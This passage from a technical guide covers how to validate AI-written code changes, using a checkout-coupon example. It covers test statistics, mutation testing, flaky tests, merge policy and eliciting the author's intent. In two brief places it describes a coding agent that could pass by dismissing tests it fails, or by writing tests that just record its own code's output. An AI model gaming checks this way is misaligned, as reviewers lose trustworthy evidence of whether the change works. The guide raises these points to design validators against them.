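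Checking an application's stored data can't replace the recording, because some failures are visible only on the screen. For example, an order might have the correct total in the database while the confirmation page is blank. *StatePortal* (2026) cites earlier work in which data checks missed such failures, so it requires the data to be correct and adds a visual check.

The seventh step matters most to whoever has to fix the fault. A developer can run a script in seconds, but may need half an hour to watch a long recording of the agent. If the script doesn't reproduce the failure, the validator should describe the finding as unconfirmed. The agent may have made a mistake, or the fault may depend on timing.

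### A discount that exists only on the page

Suppose the browser agent puts 8,000 cents of goods in the cart and enters SAVE10. The total on the page drops from 90.00 to 81.00, as the author wants. The agent clicks "Pay", sees "Order confirmed" and reports that the coupon works. A person testing the page by hand would probably reach the same conclusion.

The program's records look different:

| Evidence | What it contains |
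|---|---|
| Screenshot of the checkout | A total of 81.00 |
| The browser's request to place the order | The cart's number, but no coupon code |
| The request that reached the fake payment service | A charge of 9,000 cents |
| The new order in the database | A total of 9,000 cents and no discount |

The customer would see a total of 81.00 but pay 90.00. The coding agent wrote code that changes the total on the page, but the browser's request shows that the page doesn't send the coupon code to the server, so the server charges the ordinary price.

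Most other checks would miss this bug. The function that applies coupons is correct, so its tests pass, but the server never calls it for this order. The saved order also meets the shop's contracts, because 9,000 is a whole number of cents and equals goods plus shipping minus a discount of zero. The server sends the request to the payment company, so the browser's log isn't enough to reveal the wrong charge, and the validator has to save what the payment mock received.

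The agent can now write a script for the failure. The saved database already contains a test customer with 8,000 cents of goods in the cart, and the validator signs that customer in before the script starts:

```
def test_coupon_reaches_payment(page, payments):
    page.goto("/checkout")
    page.get_by_label("Coupon code").fill("SAVE10")
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Apply").click()
    expect(page.get_by_test_id("total")).to_have_text("81.00")
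    page.get_by_role("button", name="Pay").click()
    expect(page.get_by_text("Order confirmed")).to_be_visible()
    assert payments.last_amount() == 8100
```

`payments` is a helper that reads the requests the fake payment service received. Every line succeeds except the last, which finds 9,000 instead of 8,100. The script therefore shows that the page works as expected up to the payment, but the shop then charges the wrong amount.

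The validator can send the author one sentence, "With SAVE10, the page shows 81.00 but the shop charges 90.00", with the screenshot and the payment request. The coding agent also gets the script. When it submits a repair, the validator reruns its own protected copy. The team can then keep the script as an ordinary browser test, which will catch the same fault in later changes without an AI model.

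## How much a pass or a failure proves

Suppose the coding agent fixes the checkout page so that it sends the coupon code to the server, and the validator then runs 300 checkouts without a failure. The author wants to know how likely the next customer is to encounter a fault. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent.

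His example was a multiplication instruction on a computer at his university. The machine worked with 27-bit numbers, which allow 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At about 16,000 a second, trying each one once would have taken 30,000 years.

Small sets of inputs are an exception, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A program could test the shop's coupon function on every value of goods from 1 to 20,000 cents in a few seconds. Passing would prove the function correct for those inputs, provided the expected totals are right. It wouldn't prove that the whole checkout works, because that also depends on which products are in the cart, the order of the customer's clicks and what other customers are doing.

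### What a series of passes proves

Statistics can limit how often a program is likely to fail even if nobody has seen it fail. Suppose each checkout fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* checkouts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 checkouts would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. So after 300 clean runs, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. A simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

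95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, which works well for more than 30 cases, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

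300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate just below 1%. If the shop takes 500 orders a day, a 1% rate means five bad orders a day.

The same reasoning shows how easily random testing misses a rare fault:

chance of triggering the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 200 random inputs will trigger it only 18% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this kind of calculation to software that may fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average. A shop can accept a far higher failure rate, but a ten-minute validation run can't show that the rate is even moderately low.

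The count of test runs also has to start again from zero after every repair. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one. If the coding agent changes the checkout after the 300 runs, those runs no longer support a bound on the changed version's failure rate.

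### Why chosen tests don't give a failure rate

The formula works only if the runs are independent random samples of real use, and a validator's tests rarely are. The earlier version of the coupon function, for example, produced fractions of a cent. It would have passed three hundred tests with round numbers, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But if every price in the shop ended in 99 cents, every SAVE10 order with fewer than ten items would have had a fractional total.

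Similarly, if a browser agent buys the same product 300 times, the passes are almost no evidence that it can buy other products. A tool such as Hypothesis chooses inputs at random, but from a range that a programmer set, so any bound on the failure rate applies to inputs from that range, not to those from the shop's customers.

Deliberately chosen tests are often better at finding faults than random ones. A cart with exactly 10,000 cents of goods will reveal a mistake in the free-shipping limit, whereas a random cart between 1 and 20,000 cents has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting that value. However, passes on deliberately chosen tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

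A team that needs a rate could take a random sample of last month's carts, remove private details and apply SAVE10 to each. The resulting rate would still be approximate, because customers may buy different things when they have a coupon.

Engineers face this problem with far more dangerous systems. Littlewood describes the safety evaluation of protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The testing was intensive but didn't represent the demands of real operation, so it couldn't directly support a reliability figure. Experts combined the test results with other evidence and judged that the software would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, although the original requirement was one in 10,000.

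### What coverage and planted faults measure

Teams often judge chosen tests by how thoroughly they exercise the code. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter, because each decision must go both ways. Suppose the shop sets the price of shipping with this line:

```
shipping = 0 if goods >= 10000 else 1000
```

A single cart of 4,000 cents gives the line full statement coverage. Branch coverage also needs a cart that ships free, such as one of 12,000 cents. But if the programmer had written `>` instead of `>=`, both carts would still have the right total. A test that runs the checkout without checking the total also counts fully toward coverage.

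Mutation testing runs the tests on mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain one small planted fault, and counts how many make a test fail. In the shop's code, a mutant might replace `>=` with `>`.

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants that change the program's behaviour

Here, only a test with exactly 10,000 cents of goods detects the mutant. Scores from different tools may not be comparable, because it is hard to identify every mutant that leaves the behaviour unchanged and tools count mutants differently. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a case in which the same tests scored 26% or 41%, depending on whether the count included mutants in code that no test had run.

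Google shows mutants to developers during code review. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), developers initially classed 85% of them as unproductive. Google improved the selection and now generates at most one mutant per line. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that developers who saw the mutants wrote more and better tests, and that tests that detect such mutants tend to detect real faults too.

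Neither line coverage nor mutation score can reveal missing code. If the coding agent forgot to limit SAVE10 to one use per customer, there is no line enforcing that limit for a test to run or a mutation tool to alter. Both measures also use the current program as the baseline, even if it is wrong. If the program returns 8,100 cents when the right total is 8,200, a test that expects 8,100 will pass and can still detect many mutants.

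Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. When the models received the corrected methods, coverage and mutation scores helped show which models wrote tests that could catch the bugs. When they received the buggy methods, coverage was no longer a reliable guide, and the researchers couldn't use mutation scores because mutation testing leaves out any test that fails on the current code. A validator checking an AI-written change has to allow for the possibility that the new code is buggy too.

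Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI models reviewing computer hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs that AI had written, but only 9 of 504 faults planted in the same designs. The models read the designs rather than writing tests, so this is only indirect evidence about mutation scores.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examined AI-written programs and tests. The researchers discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test could expose them, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests selected for high coverage or high mutation scores triggered 32–39% of those faults but detected only 1–2%, mainly because the expected results were wrong. Mutation testing did hardly better than coverage. These faults are worst cases rather than a typical sample, but they show that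 a high coverage or mutation score means little when the expected results come from the wrong source.

### How good AI-written test suites are

Given a good specification, current models usually write tests with the right expected results, but the tests cover too few situations. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had six coding agents write complete sets of tests for 165 open-source command-line programs, using a detailed specification of each program but not its code. The researchers ran each set of tests on the original program and on an average of 74 faulty copies, each of which broke one requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote the programs from the same specifications.

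| Model | Faulty copies detected | Tests that passed on the original program | Existing tests that the agent's own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

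The best agents could build most of a program correctly but missed about half the faults when they wrote its tests. One specification required a search command to accept several files. A faulty copy ignored the second file, and Sol's tests missed this because they never supplied more than one. The program also had to produce a script for Elvish, a command-line shell. Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so it accepted a script for a different shell.

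Giving Sol a working copy of the program to try out only raised its score from 37.7% to 38.1%. More reasoning helped more, with Sol detecting 31.3% of the faults at its low setting and 46.5% at a very high one. The specification made the largest difference. On 30 programs with extensive documentation, replacing the researchers' specification with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%. The shopkeeper's eleven-word request is far less detailed than either the specification or the documentation.

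The planted faults were deliberately narrow, and 73% of them were each caught by exactly one existing test, so faults that break a feature more broadly should be easier to detect. The newest models in the study date from September 2026, and later ones may do better.

Adding tests from other AI models helps only a little, because the models tend to miss the same faults. Opus's tests alone detected 54% of all the faulty copies. Adding the tests from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%, which left 41% undetected. If the three had missed faults independently, only about 18% would have remained. Littlewood describes the same pattern in programs that separate teams write for the same task. These programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A clean report from a second validator is therefore weaker evidence than one from an independent check would be,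 especially if both validators use similar models.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate validator can produce many false alarms, because most changes have no serious fault. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of 1,000 changes have a serious fault, and the validator finds 60% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would correctly flag 30 changes and wrongly flag about 29, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

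| | Validator raises an alarm | Validator reports no problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No serious fault | 29 | 921 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

About half the alarms are right. After a clean report, the chance of a serious fault is:

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 2.1%

The clean report lowers the risk that a change is faulty from 5% to 2.1%, but 20 faulty changes still get through. A company with 200 pull requests a day would merge that many every five days.

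These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If only 1% of changes had a serious fault, 17% of the alarms would be right. The rate of false alarms matters even more. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about 22% of correct designs. If the validator flagged good changes at that rate, it would raise 209 false alarms and 30 correct ones, so only one alarm in eight would be right. Developers who see that many false alarms may stop reading any alarms, unless they can dismiss each false one within minutes, as Meta's engineers could.

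### What a sandbox reproduces poorly

These calculations apply only to faults that can appear in the sandbox. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the result to calculate how reliable it would be in another. The shop's sandbox differs from its real server in several ways that could hide a fault in the coupon change.

The sandbox usually handles one checkout at a time. On the day the shop advertises SAVE10, hundreds of customers may use the coupon within a minute, and their requests may all wait for the same database row that counts coupon uses. The browser in the sandbox is also close to the server, so the discount appears at once, but on a slow phone connection a customer may click "Pay" before it appears.

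Invented data is also smaller and tidier than real data. A search that takes milliseconds on 50 test orders could take half a minute on ten years of real orders. Some old customer records may lack a field that every test customer has.

Other faults take time to appear. If each coupon lookup leaves a little memory in use, the shop may run perfectly for the ten minutes that the sandbox exists and crash after a week. Some faults take far longer: Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. Faults this rare matter mainly when a great many machines run the same program.

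Configuration and hardware can also differ. The real server might have a different tax setting, less memory or another type of processor, and customers use phones and browsers that the validator never tested. A program can compare the settings in the sandbox and on the real server, and a separate test can simulate many customers at once, but neither will cover everything.

A gradual release can cover some of the rest. The shop sends a random share of its customers to the new version and watches for failures before it moves the others. These orders are samples of current use, so the 3/n formula is a reasonable guide, but collecting enough of them may take a while. If the shop gets 500 orders a day, it would take 60 days to collect 300 orders with 1% of customers on the new version, or three days with 20%. Someone also has to check the charged amounts, because a wrong total doesn't cause an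 error message.

### Flaky tests and retries

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so neither result proves much by itself. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined almost 4.9 million CI runs from 1,960 open-source Java projects in 2023 and 2024. Developers had repeated 52,610 of them, not counting runs that only needed a maintainer's approval to start. In 68% of the repeated runs, part of the run both passed and failed on the same code. That is 0.7% of all the runs, but the true share is probably higher because developers never repeated most of them.

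Flaky tests caused 65% of these inconsistent failures, network problems 16%, and trouble fetching dependencies 6%. In 29% of the affected runs, it took at least two repeats to reveal the inconsistency.

Many teams retry a failed test automatically and accept the change if any attempt passes, which can hide a real fault. Suppose new checkout code charges the customer twice whenever two requests arrive in a particular order, which happens in a third of test runs. With up to three retries, all four attempts fail only 1.2% of the time, so the team accepts the faulty change 98.8% of the time.

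A safer rule uses repeats to find the cause of the failure instead of replacing the first result:

1. Keep the first failure in the report, with its logs.
2. Run the test 30 times on the head version and 30 times on the base version, each time from the same fresh state.
3. If only the head version fails, treat the failure as a fault in the change, even if most runs pass.
4. If both versions fail about equally often, report that the test was already flaky and have someone repair it.
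5. If the failure never returns, mark it as unexplained and repeat the test overnight.

Ten runs of the base version can miss an intermittent failure that 30 would probably catch. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) found intermittent failures in only 7 of 2,162 commits, but in one of those the tests failed in 5 of 30 runs. A test that fails one time in six will pass ten times in a row 16% of the time, but 30 times in a row only 0.4% of the time. So if the validator ran the base version only ten times, it could wrongly attribute an old problem to the change.

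For a new feature such as SAVE10, which the base version lacks, an intermittent failure should count as a fault until someone finds another cause.

The rarest failures are unlikely to show up in any practical number of repeats. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that if a test fails once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 repeats have less than a 10% chance of revealing the failure. It recommends a few repeats for each change, more overnight and the most before a release.

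Tests that fail together often share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests failed in clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each. If 14 checkout tests fail at once, it makes sense to check the database before reading the tests one by one.

### How to sort a failure

A failure can come from the change, a wrong test, the environment or flakiness. The validator can usually tell these apart by working through the following steps in order:

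1. Check that the run reached the behaviour under test. If the sandbox failed before the checkout opened, the verdict is "could not run".
2. Repeat the test as described above. If the result varies, compare how often each version fails.
3. Look at the result on the base version. If that version fails in the same way every time, the fault is old or the test is wrong, and the change probably isn't responsible.
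4. Find the source of the expected result. If it came from the request, the documentation or the base version, the likely cause is a fault in the change. If a model guessed it, the test may be wrong.

The earlier failure, in which the page showed 81.00 but the shop charged 90.00, is a fault in the change. The run reached the payment service, and the recorded script reproduces the failure every time. The base version has no coupons, so it can't serve as a comparison, but the expected charge follows from the author's request and their answer about shipping.

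A test that requires the exact message "Coupon applied" may fail just as repeatably, but nobody asked for that wording, so the test is wrong. A validator that concludes a test is wrong should give its reason. The coding agent shouldn't make that decision, because it could then easily pass by dismissing any test it fails.

### Which results should block a merge

A check should block the merge automatically only if its result is repeatable and its expected result comes from a reliable source. Other results may still justify holding the change until a person has looked at it.

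| Result | What happens to the merge |
|---|---|
| Customers repeatedly pay the wrong amount or can't check out | Blocked until someone fixes it |
| Old behaviour changes, or the change breaks a contract | Held until the author confirms or rejects it |
| A test fails sometimes on the head version and never on the base version | Held until someone finds the cause |
| The validator could not run the test | Held until a person has read the reason |
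| A test fails equally often on both versions | Allowed, with a separate report |
| A model dislikes something but can't show a failure | Allowed, with a comment |

Some people would also block changes whose tests are too weak. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) proposes requiring new tests to fail on the old code and detect at least 75% of planted faults. The first condition is useful for bug fixes, but tests for a new feature can easily meet it. The second is hard to justify as a fixed minimum, because no agent in *TestSuiteBench* averaged above 56%, and the score depends on which faults the tool plants and how it counts them. A coding agent required to reach 75% could also write many tests that record whatever its code does. Showing the change's author a few undetected faults would be more useful, such as "The tests still pass if an order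 of exactly 10,000 cents pays for shipping".

Blocking can be worthwhile even when half the alarms are false. In the illustration above, if a person needs ten minutes to examine each of the 59 alarms, finding the 30 serious faults takes about ten hours, or roughly 20 minutes per fault. With 209 false alarms instead of 29, it would take about 40 hours. The team might then block only on the first kind of result in the table and report the others as comments.

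People need a way to override a block, and the validator should record who overrode it and why. Over a few months, these records show how many alarms were correct, and customers' fault reports show what the validator missed. The team can then replace the invented 60% and 3% with estimates for its own software.

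## Whether the change does what its author wanted

A validator can run every check correctly and still pass a coupon the author never wanted, because people state only part of what they want. Until the author confirmed that SAVE10 covers shipping, the total for 8,000 cents of goods could have been 8,100 cents with shipping discounted or 8,200 without, and both were consistent with the request. More runs wouldn't have shown which total the author wanted, because each version would have returned the same total every time.

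### One request, four programs

The answer about shipping leaves another gap. Orders ship free once the goods reach 10,000 cents, but SAVE10 lowers the price of 10,500 cents of goods to 9,450. The request doesn't settle whether that order still ships free, and the author may never have thought about it. Together, the two gaps allow four programs:

| Program | Discount covers | Free shipping depends on the price | Total for 8,000 cents of goods | Total for 10,500 | Total for 12,000 |
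|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goods and shipping | Before the discount | 8,100 | 9,450 | 10,800 |
| B | Goods only | Before the discount | 8,200 | 9,450 | 10,800 |
| C | Goods and shipping | After the discount | 8,100 | 10,350 | 10,800 |
| D | Goods only | After the discount | 8,200 | 10,450 | 10,800 |

All four programs leave orders without a coupon unchanged, charge whole cents for these carts, and never charge more with the coupon than without it. They also agree on the largest cart, so a validator that tested only large orders would not detect any difference. Under program D, a customer with exactly 10,000 cents of goods would save nothing, because the 1,000-cent discount would bring back the 1,000-cent shipping charge.

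A written specification, like an oracle, is correct only if it is both sound and complete. If the author wants program A, the rule "SAVE10 lowers the total" is complete but not sound, because it allows the right totals but also wrong ones, such as 8,200 cents or 1 cent. Software can sometimes prove that two written specifications are equivalent. But as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, it can't check whether a specification matches what the user intends, because only the user knows what they intend.

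### How far context settles the meaning

People also give colleagues short requests, and those colleagues usually do the right thing. The shop's code, documentation and past decisions may show what "the order" means, and a model can read all of them quickly. If the checkout already has an `order_total` that includes shipping, and last year's student discount applied to it, a coding agent has good reason to discount shipping too. Many other unstated details don't matter, because the author would be happy with any sensible choice.

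This is a strong reply to the argument from unstated intent. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark, relied on the same idea. The AI agents investigating suspicious tasks could read each project's code, because nearby code and conventions often resolve an apparent ambiguity.

But past decisions show only what somebody wanted at the time. The student discount may have covered shipping by mistake, and the author may want SAVE10 to work differently. If the shop has never had a discount, its history gives no guidance on the cart with 10,500 cents of goods.

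The usual reading of a request can also differ from what a particular person meant. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A model will typically write code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Someone who wanted only the numbers that appear once would expect 1, 3, 4.

A validator that reads the same files as the coding agent is likely to make the same guess about what the author wanted, so their agreement adds little evidence that the guess is right.

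### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 on how often maintainers would merge changes that pass their tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score AI solutions to real issues. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each one without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

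Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR used this figure to adjust the AI's results:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

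The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and only some of the reasons concern what the software was meant to do.

| Reason for rejection | What was wrong | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Core function | The change didn't resolve the issue, or had bugs | Better tests for a bug, a question to the author for a misunderstanding |
| Other code | The change broke something unrelated | A comparison of the base and head versions |
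| Code quality | The code was verbose or ignored the project's standards | Reading the code |

The 24-point gap therefore probably overstates how often the models misunderstood the behaviour maintainers wanted. The mix of reasons for failure also changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures came from poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

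Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers had no CI results, which made their job harder, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

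The 68% figure means that experienced maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so even a perfect validator couldn't predict every merge decision.

### When the tests and the request disagree

Tests can be stricter or looser than the request they are meant to check. OpenAI found both problems in 2026 when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that gives a model a description of a change to an existing program and scores the result with hidden tests. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

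An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The faults fell into four main categories, each of which could also affect checks on the coupon.

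| Fault | Example for the coupon | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict | The test requires a function named `apply_coupon`, which nobody asked for | Rejects correct changes |
| Request incomplete | The test expects 8,200 cents, but the request mentions only "the order" | Rejects a reasonable reading |
| Test covers too little | The test checks only that SAVE10 lowers the total | Accepts wrong discounts |
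| Request misleading | The request mentions a discount on goods, but the test expects 8,100 cents | Rejects whoever follows the request |

If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. These passes make up at least 8% or 14% of the whole benchmark, depending on which of the two counts is used. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement in some of those tasks, and the tests may have accepted incomplete work in others.

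OpenAI traces many of the faults to how such benchmarks are made. The tasks come from the histories of real projects, where people often settled the details in long discussions. The tests checked for the solution those people had chosen.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in blaming a benchmark for their failures, but its audit also casts doubt on their passes. Overly strict tests are less common in some benchmarks than in others. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and when METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 changes that had failed its tests, they found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

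### Asking before the code exists

The coding agent can avoid many of these disagreements by asking the author questions before it starts. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They adapted 100 jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for the original work. A model received an incomplete request and some project files, and could question another AI that played the client and had the complete requirements. The model then had to build the software without further contact. A job counted as successful only if the software passed every test.

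| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The request and files | 6% | 5% |
| The request, files and client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The top row shows that context alone was rarely enough to complete a job. Without asking anything, Luna scored about 41% on questions about the client's requirements, so it had inferred a fair amount. But each job had several requirements, and one wrong guess was enough to fail it. The comparison is harsh, because the researchers chose requests with important details missing, and a new project offers less context than an established shop. With the client's answers, the best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs.

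A model can misunderstand a requirement even after the client has explained it. The researchers questioned a separate copy of each model after its conversation with the client. Depending on the model, the copy was wrong about 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% after a wrong explanation. Before the coding agent writes any code, a validator could check its understanding by asking what a customer with 10,500 cents of goods and SAVE10 should pay.

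Unlike real authors, the simulated client knew every answer. In the original conversations, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest later. Asking questions at the start therefore can't replace checking the finished change.

### Confirming concrete examples

An author may find it hard to list every rule for a coupon but can quickly judge an example such as "10,500 cents of goods with SAVE10 costs 9,450". Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested a tool called TiCoder that chooses such examples automatically:

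1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test if necessary.

If p candidates pass a test and f candidates fail it, the test's score is:

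score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

An example with 12,000 cents of goods and a total of 10,800 cents scores 0 because all four coupon programs pass it. An example with 8,000 cents of goods and a total of 8,100 scores 1 because A and C pass it while B and D fail. An example with 10,500 cents of goods and a total of 9,450 also scores 1, but A and B pass it while C and D fail. If the author confirms both of these last two totals, only program A remains.

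An earlier paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent.

In the user study, 15 programmers had to find the correct program, if there was one, among suggestions from GPT-3.5. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when they first answered yes or no to its examples. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, an improvement too small to rule out chance.

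One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the tasks were short. The participants began with a clear description of what each function should do, so the study shows that examples help people recognise a program that fits an intent they already have. It didn't test whether examples help someone who hasn't yet decided what the code should do.

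TiCoder also asks only about points on which the candidates differ. If every candidate discounts shipping, the author never sees a question about it. For the coupon, a validator could instead ask a model to list different readings of the request and find one cart for which they give different results. For a large change, this also takes less work than writing many complete candidate programs.

### From answers to rules

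A confirmed example covers only one cart. If the author also confirms the rule "free shipping depends on the price before the discount", the validator can test it on hundreds of carts. Researchers use the term intent formalization for translating an informal request into statements that a program can check. The result may be a few tests, a contract, or a specification complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it.

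*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) recommends a formal language that reads like ordinary English, so that users who can't program can check statements written in it themselves.

Even experts can approve a rule that is too weak. *Intent Formalization* describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automatic check found the gap. A validator can help the author notice such gaps by showing what a rule would permit, as in "This rule would allow a total of 1 cent with SAVE10. Is that acceptable?"

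*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Aporia, that asks yes/no questions about a planned feature, keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and turns each answer into tests. In the study, 14 programmers added features, such as rules about who could see a paper, to a program for managing conference papers. Each used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

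The participants described from memory what their software did. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let those users open a paper's PDF.

Participants made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, and nine of the 14 said it raised points they hadn't thought of. Seven voiced doubts about what they had built with Claude Code only when the researchers asked them to describe it in a questionnaire. This suggests that people sometimes form part of their intent only when asked, so the coding agent couldn't have found it in the request or anywhere else.

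The study was small, and it measured whether people knew what their code did, not whether they were still happy with it after a month of use. Some participants found questions irrelevant or too obvious, and opinions of the generated tests were mixed.

Once the code exists, the validator can also show the author what changed, much as Meta's system described old and new behaviour to engineers. For the coupon, it might report: "An order with 10,500 cents of goods costs 10,500 without a code and 9,450 with SAVE10. It ships free in both cases." This can reveal an unwanted effect that nobody thought to ask about. A few carts near the shop's limits would be more useful than a table of 300, where the author could easily miss the one that matters.

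### What reviewers want before they approve

Two papers from October 2026 describe what reviewers look for, but both use the same survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, so they aren't independent evidence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares the respondents' answers about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Respondents who said that they | Human-written | AI-written |
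|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they can't resolve an uncertainty in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Want a clear statement of intent and constraints at the start | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Want someone to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

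A statement of intent was still the most popular request for AI-written changes, but far fewer respondents chose it than for human-written ones. One reason may be that a description written by an AI is weak evidence of what any person wanted. A respondent said, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to." When an AI had written the code, respondents also ranked running it higher among the activities that take up their time, and reading the description lower.

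*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether, once a change had passed CI, they would accept it without requesting more explanation. When the change reorganised code and was described as leaving its behaviour the same, 52.3% were likely to accept it if a human had written it, compared with 19.7% if an AI had. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

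Respondents described what they would do, and they always answered about human-written changes before AI-written ones, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

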